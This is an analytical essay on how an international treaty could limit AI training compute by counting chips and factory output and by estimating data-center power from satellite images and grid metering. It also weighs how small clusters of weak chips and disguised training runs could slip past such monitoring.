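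Once inspectors know where the chips are, a simpler option is to replace the fast cables between them with slow ones. The chips can then still run models but not train large ones. This should work especially well on weak chips, because a training run needs more of them and they have to exchange more data. A limit on training runs depends on a cluster limit, because inspectors need the cluster limit to locate the chips.

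### Control of factories and memory

Officials can also count chips when they are made. The draft would put inspectors in factories that make HBM and logic dies, and then at packaging, testing and assembly, so that every new AI chip goes to a registered site. Factories that inspectors can't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The United States and China could also agree to cap the world's annual production.

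Restricting memory and chipmaking machines is the strongest of the four approaches for a relative aim. HBM is the scarcest part in Chinese AI chips, so these restrictions limit the total number of chips China can make. Combining weak chips makes the memory shortage worse, because an Ascend 950DT carries about 285 GB of memory for each H100e of computing power, three and a half times as much as an H100.

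Scher and colleagues write that inspectors could recognize an AI chip by its large amount of HBM and its circuits for multiplying matrices. But Huawei's Ascend 950PR probably has no HBM. Inspectors who tracked only HBM would miss it, so they would have to count logic dies as well.

Monitoring is easiest where few companies can make a part. Scher and colleagues point out that TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, only ASML builds EUV machines, and two or three companies dominate HBM. Chinese factories are a growing exception. Foreign controls can slow their production but don't reveal how much they make. Inspectors could count the output only if China let them in.

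Even perfect monitoring of factories would not cover the chips that already exist. About 1.8 million H100e are in China, over 4,000 times what an evader needs to reach 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. Some proposals leave old chips alone because new ones will soon outnumber them. Scher and colleagues object that the danger depends on "the absolute number of unmonitored chips", not their share of the total. Their argument is sound if the aim is to keep computing below a fixed limit, but old chips do matter less as the total grows if the aim is to limit an evader's share of it.

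### How far down the range of chips rules must reach

An absolute limit has to cover much older chips than a relative one. About 3,400 of Nvidia's 2017 V100 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in 90 days on roughly 1.5 MW of IT power. The 2023 export controls don't restrict the V100 because its total processing performance (TPP) and performance density are both too low.

The still older P100 would also work. An evader would need about 20,000 of them and 8 MW of power, and the electricity would cost about $900,000 at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. These figures generously assume that the old chips also reach 30 percent of peak speed. P100s cost too much to run in most data centers, but a government willing to break a treaty would probably accept the expense.

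The draft defines advanced chips as those made with a 28 nm or more advanced process, which includes both models. It also counts broken and retired chips as working until inspectors certify that they have been destroyed. That would stop dealers from repairing chips discarded by American companies and selling them to an unregistered site.

Small purchases of weak chips are harder to catch. In their notes to the draft, Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring sales above 1 H100e. A buyer could buy six H20s at a time without reaching that level, and three such purchases would provide 18 chips, enough to exceed the memory limit for a cluster. Counting memory as well as speed at the point of sale would catch these purchases, but officials would have to record many more small sales.

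If the rules set the limit too low, they would cover ordinary computers. An H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, so the limit of 16 H100e equals 48 to 160 PCs. Few people own that many, and 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. But an animation studio, a university laboratory or a large gaming café could exceed the limit with ordinary graphics cards. Three desktop computers with 512 GB of shared memory each, such as Apple's Mac Studio, could also exceed it, depending on the treaty's precise definition of an AI chip, which Scher and colleagues leave to an annex.

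Better algorithms would bring more ordinary computers under the rules every year. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year, so the cluster limit would have to fall at the same rate to give the same protection. From 16 H100e, it would drop to about five after one year, two after two years and 0.6 after three. It would reach the computing power of a single home PC in roughly three and a half to four and a half years.

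This is why the draft restricts research that makes training more efficient. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but that without them governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which would be morally undesirable and possibly unworkable. By their reasoning, counting weak chips works only as long as governments can also slow algorithmic progress.

### Whether anyone could enforce such low limits

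Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to be able to locate data centers with about 10,000 H100e. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. A cluster of 433 H100e, which could break the ban in 90 days, would fall in the uncertain range.

Their timetable could also give a hidden cluster of between 120 and 1,000 H100e time to finish a banned training run before authorities were due to find it. Authorities would have to find every cluster above 1,000 H100e by the tenth day, those above 100 by the hundredth day and the rest within two years, although the treaty text allows only 120 days for all of them. Scher and colleagues calculate training times with 8-bit numbers and 50 percent of peak speed. On those assumptions, 1,000 H100e would reach 10²⁴ operations in 12 days, and 120 H100e would take 97 days.

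A reader of MIRI's explanation of its thresholds on the forum LessWrong objected more broadly that planners should start from what governments can enforce. If developers could build superintelligence with only 10²⁰ operations, which he thinks possible, they would need about 27 hours on a single H100. No government could police that, so he wants a plan that doesn't rely on such a limit.

MIRI's post concedes much of this. It says that inspectors probably couldn't reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s, and it deliberately gives ease of monitoring little weight. It relies partly on how long training would take. On its assumptions, 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, which would be an unprecedentedly long training run and might give inspectors a chance to detect it.

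Their main reason for a low limit is that nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would need. They compare AI developers to a driver in fog who is heading toward a cliff at an unknown distance and should brake hard. They also expect any agreement to take one or two years to come into force. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would by then achieve what takes 3 to 9 × 10²⁴ at the time of writing. DeepSeek used an amount near the low end of that range for its R1 model.

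This is a good reason to set the limit low, but it doesn't make a low limit enforceable. The objection is strongest if dangerous training needs very little computation, in which case counting chips of any quality would fail. If dangerous training needs 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, governments could raise the cluster limit and look for thousands of H100e instead of dozens. The higher limit would cover fewer ordinary computers and make violations easier to find. Horinger would still be far above any such limit.

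Better hardware could eventually make small clusters easier to monitor. Ansari reviews proposals for chips that count their own operations and stop at a limit. Chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and the chips would take another four years to become widespread enough. The weak chips already in China don't have such counters. Scher and colleagues think engineers could add some controls to existing chips within one or two years, but only after inspectors had found the chips.

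All of this assumes that China takes part. In another post, MIRI argues that an agreement could work without every country, because a coalition that controls advanced chips, factories and cloud access could deter and detect projects elsewhere. That is plausible for a country that has to import its chips, but China will make about 1.1 million H100e in 2026. An outside coalition could slow that production by withholding machines and memory, but it couldn't register the chips, and one in every 2,500 of them would be enough to exceed the draft's limit in 90 days.

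## Whether rules could count megawatts instead of chips

Electricity use can help inspectors find large AI data centers, but it is a poor measure of how much computing those sites can do. Foreign analysts can see a data center's cooling equipment in satellite images. Weak chips need more cooling equipment than strong chips doing the same work, so a data center that uses them should be easier to find. But Nvidia's current chips provide about 2.5 times as much computing power per megawatt as the Ascends at Horinger, and power readings alone can't reliably distinguish a data center from an aluminum smelter.

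### Estimating a site's power from its cooling

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment around a data center limits the power its computers can draw. The procedure in Epoch AI's *Methodology* has four main steps:

1. Find a candidate site through news reports, company announcements or satellite images. Confirm it by three features that warehouses and factories rarely combine: large cooling units, a row of backup generators and a substation.
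2. Identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and measure features such as their fans. A statistical model of hundreds of commercial products converts these into cooling capacity.
3. Divide the total by an overhead for the heat from power supplies and lighting, which gives IT power.
4. Work out which chips the site holds, and multiply their number by their speed.

In symbols:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

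computing power = (IT power ÷ IT power per chip) × speed per chip

At Google's data center in Omaha, for example, one building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists the towers' water flow, which implies about 212 MW.

Analysts can check the images against permits and company statements. Data centers normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often gives the generators' number and size. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of each building's total power, from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. Images can also show whether a building is running. At Horinger, Epoch AI looked for parked cars, water vapor above the cooling towers and the colored blurs that spinning fans leave in a satellite image.

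Individual estimates of IT power are usually good but occasionally far off. Product specifications suggest that a site's true cooling capacity could be half or twice what the model predicts. The model's estimates were 77 to 118 percent of the other figures Epoch AI had for comparison, though Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on those same figures. Misidentifying the cooling equipment causes larger errors. Researchers first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Wisconsin site for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

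Computing power is harder to estimate than electrical power. When nobody has disclosed a site's chips, Epoch AI infers them from what the owner bought about three months earlier. A 170 MW site like Horinger could have the computing power of about 47,000 H100s if it used the Ascend 950DT, or 200,000 if it used the chips at Colossus 2. Its cooling towers would look much the same in a photograph in either case.

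Epoch AI's database began with 13 American sites, which held about 15 percent of the world's AI computing power (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and 44 percent, and by 3 December Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46 percent, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. Much of the rest may be in data centers below 100 MW, which attract less news coverage. A small research group working mostly from public sources can therefore find about half of the world's AI computing power, but enforcing a treaty would require finding nearly all of it.

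### What 100 megawatts allows

Suppose a treaty limited every site to 100 MW of IT power. The table shows how much computing power this limit would allow, using Epoch AI's latest figures for the American sites. The last column shows how long a site would need for a training run of 10²⁶ operations at 30 percent of peak speed.

| Chips | H100e per MW | Computing power at 100 MW (H100e) | Days to 10²⁶ operations |
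|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips, as at Colossus 2 | 1,184 | 118,000 | 33 |
| Amazon's chips, as at New Carlisle | 789 | 79,000 | 49 |
| Ascend 910B and 910C, as at Horinger | 476 | 48,000 | 82 |
| Ascend 950DT, as planned at Horinger | 274 | 27,000 | 142 |

China would have little reason to accept this limit, since it would give American companies 2.5 to 4.3 times as much computing power per site. Negotiators could set different limits, such as 100 MW for China and 40 MW for the United States, which would allow roughly equal computing power with the chips at Horinger and Colossus 2. But each side would have to know which chips the other was using, both to agree on those numbers and to keep them fair as companies replaced their hardware. With that information, they might as well limit computing power directly.

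A power limit also rewards companies for getting around its purpose. A company under a megawatt limit can add computing power every time it replaces old chips with faster ones, without breaking any rule. A limit on computing power would count that increase against the company's allowance.

### How fast the limit would have to fall

The doubling times that Epoch AI found for the largest sites, seven months for computing power and ten for IT power, imply that computing power per megawatt grows each year by a factor of:

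2^(12/7) ÷ 2^(12/10) = 3.28 ÷ 2.30 ≈ 1.43

Efficiency at the largest sites has therefore improved by roughly 40 percent a year. A limit of 100 MW would have to fall by 30 percent a year to hold computing power constant, to 70 MW after one year, 49 after two and 34 after three.

This schedule tracks efficiency at the best American sites, and Huawei's isn't improving as fast. If Chinese sites still ran 476 H100e per megawatt after three years, 34 MW would support about 16,000 H100e in China and 118,000 in the United States. A limit that kept computing power constant for American companies would cut the computing power of a Chinese site by two-thirds.

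Better algorithms would require the limit to fall faster. If the computation needed for a given level of ability also falls threefold a year, the power needed falls more than fourfold a year. A 100 MW limit would then have to drop below 10 MW within about 19 months to give the same protection. Satellites can't reliably pick out sites smaller than roughly 10 MW.

Progress would be slower under a treaty that restricted research. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) uses an estimate that, under such a treaty, algorithms would improve by 50 percent a year and computing power per dollar by 6 percent. If energy efficiency also improved by 6 percent a year, the limit would take about five years to reach 10 MW.

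### Telling AI from other uses of power

An electricity meter records how much power a customer uses but not what for. A data center with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW around the clock. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that many smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants do too. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10 GW, some as large as 500 MW. A 1 MW data center draws about as much as a large hospital, hotel or cold-storage warehouse.

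Even a confirmed computing center may not be used for AI. Ansari notes that climate simulations and financial models also draw heavy, steady power, and that no published study measures how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm. Even a low rate could produce many false alarms, because AI sites are a small minority of large loads. In a hypothetical group of 2,000 steady industrial loads, 20 are AI data centers. A test that finds all 20 but wrongly flags 5 percent of the others would produce 99 false alarms, so inspectors would visit about five sites without AI for every AI data center.

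Measurements inside a known data center can reveal much more. Training repeats the same sequence of calculations, so its power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm, while the power use of inference varies with users' requests. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used a model of data center loads to develop a detector that picks out this rhythm at the meter of a whole facility. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the power draw of one real Nvidia H200 chip ten million times a second while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their software separated training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models that were new to it.

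Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four ways of disguising training as inference, and an improved detector caught at least 99 percent of the training in three of them. That is better than Scher and Thiergart expected in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), where they judged that this kind of classification would likely be difficult against a determined government. But someone has to attach the probe to the chip, so the method helps only after inspectors have found the site and gained entry.

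### How small a site inspectors can find

Researchers on AI treaties have treated electricity as one clue among several. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, proposed combining grid data with infrared images, and noted that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to plan nuclear inspections. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, added records from companies that supply data centers with specialized equipment. Scher and Thiergart preferred to track the chips, because few companies make them and several data centers can share one training run.

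Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to find data centers reliably down to about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s, if nobody is trying to hide them. Above that size, operators usually need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. A 10 MW data center can fit into about 2,000 square meters, and a cooling tower is unusual on a building that small, since only 3 percent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have one. At 1 MW, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hotel or supermarket. At 100 kW, the whole data center can fit into a shipping container.

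The evidence for the 10 MW figure is thin. It comes mainly from one image-recognition program, which found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

Scher and colleagues reach a similar threshold for electricity data in their draft treaty. They rate power monitoring as very useful for checking another country's clusters of 10,000 H100e or more, and give it no role for clusters of 1,000 or fewer. They would follow up unusual loads with visits, which might mean sending inspectors to every aluminum smelter. They also expect governments to share electricity data more readily than most other intelligence.

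Parshall is much more optimistic about what a country can find within its own borders. Sixteen H100s, the draft treaty's cluster limit, draw about 26 kW with cooling, as much as 20 American households. Utilities already find smaller loads. Sacramento's utility identified customers who averaged more than 3.8 kW and gave the lists to police looking for cannabis growers. BC Hydro, British Columbia's power company, compared the electricity entering local lines with what its meters recorded, and cut theft by more than 80 percent.

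AI chips also run day and night, which is rare among ordinary businesses. In one sample of metered buildings that averaged more than 50 kW, fewer than 1 percent had such a steady load. Where the records are inconclusive, Parshall would send inspectors to randomly chosen sites. In many of the scenarios studied, a few thousand to 30,000 visits a year would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least part of a forbidden project within two years. US workplace-safety officials already make about 30,000 inspections a year.

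These results apply when the authorities trust the meters, which is reasonable for a government policing private companies on its own territory. It is much less reasonable when the government itself is under suspicion, because its own utilities may hold the records. To check each other this way, the United States and China would each have to open their grid data to the other and let inspectors test whether the data were genuine.

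### Whether weak chips are easier to oversee

The extra power that weak chips need affects detection most for medium-sized projects. The table shows the IT power needed to finish training runs of three sizes in 90 days, with chips again running at 30 percent of peak speed.

| Training run | Nvidia chips, as at Colossus 2 | Older Ascends, as at Horinger | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 0.4 MW | 0.9 MW | 1.6 MW |
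| 10²⁵ operations | 4 MW | 9 MW | 16 MW |
| 10²⁶ operations | 37 MW | 91 MW | 158 MW |

If the largest run took place at a single site, satellites could find it whichever chips it used. For the middle run, a site with Nvidia chips would fall below the 10 MW threshold, while one with the 950DT would be above it. The smallest run, which the draft treaty would ban, stays far below the threshold in every column. Less efficient chips therefore help inspectors enforce limits of around 10²⁵ operations, but satellites still couldn't enforce the strictest proposed limit.

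This advantage holds even on China's large grid. Data centers use a much smaller share of electricity there than in the United States, so anyone searching Chinese power records would have far more unrelated demand to exclude, but utilities measure individual customers and local lines as well as the national total. A 20 MW data center is as large a load on a Chinese line as on an American line of the same capacity, and its cooling towers look the same from above regardless of the size of the grid.

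Spare power makes more difference to the paperwork a new site generates. Getting a grid connection in the United States is slow and produces applications and permits, many of them public. A developer in Inner Mongolia can connect sooner, and Epoch AI finds fewer public permits in some countries than in others. Foreign analysts may therefore learn of a Chinese site only when construction begins. They would still have time to react, since large Chinese campuses take more than a year to begin operating.

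Megawatts would work better as a trigger for inspection than as a limit. A treaty could require countries to declare every site above 10 MW and admit inspectors, who would count the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers of that size worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Inspectors could visit that many in a year. Lowering the trigger to 0.1 MW would raise the number to between 10,000 and 30,000 data centers, not counting other sites that could exceed the threshold, such as smelters, hospitals and warehouses.
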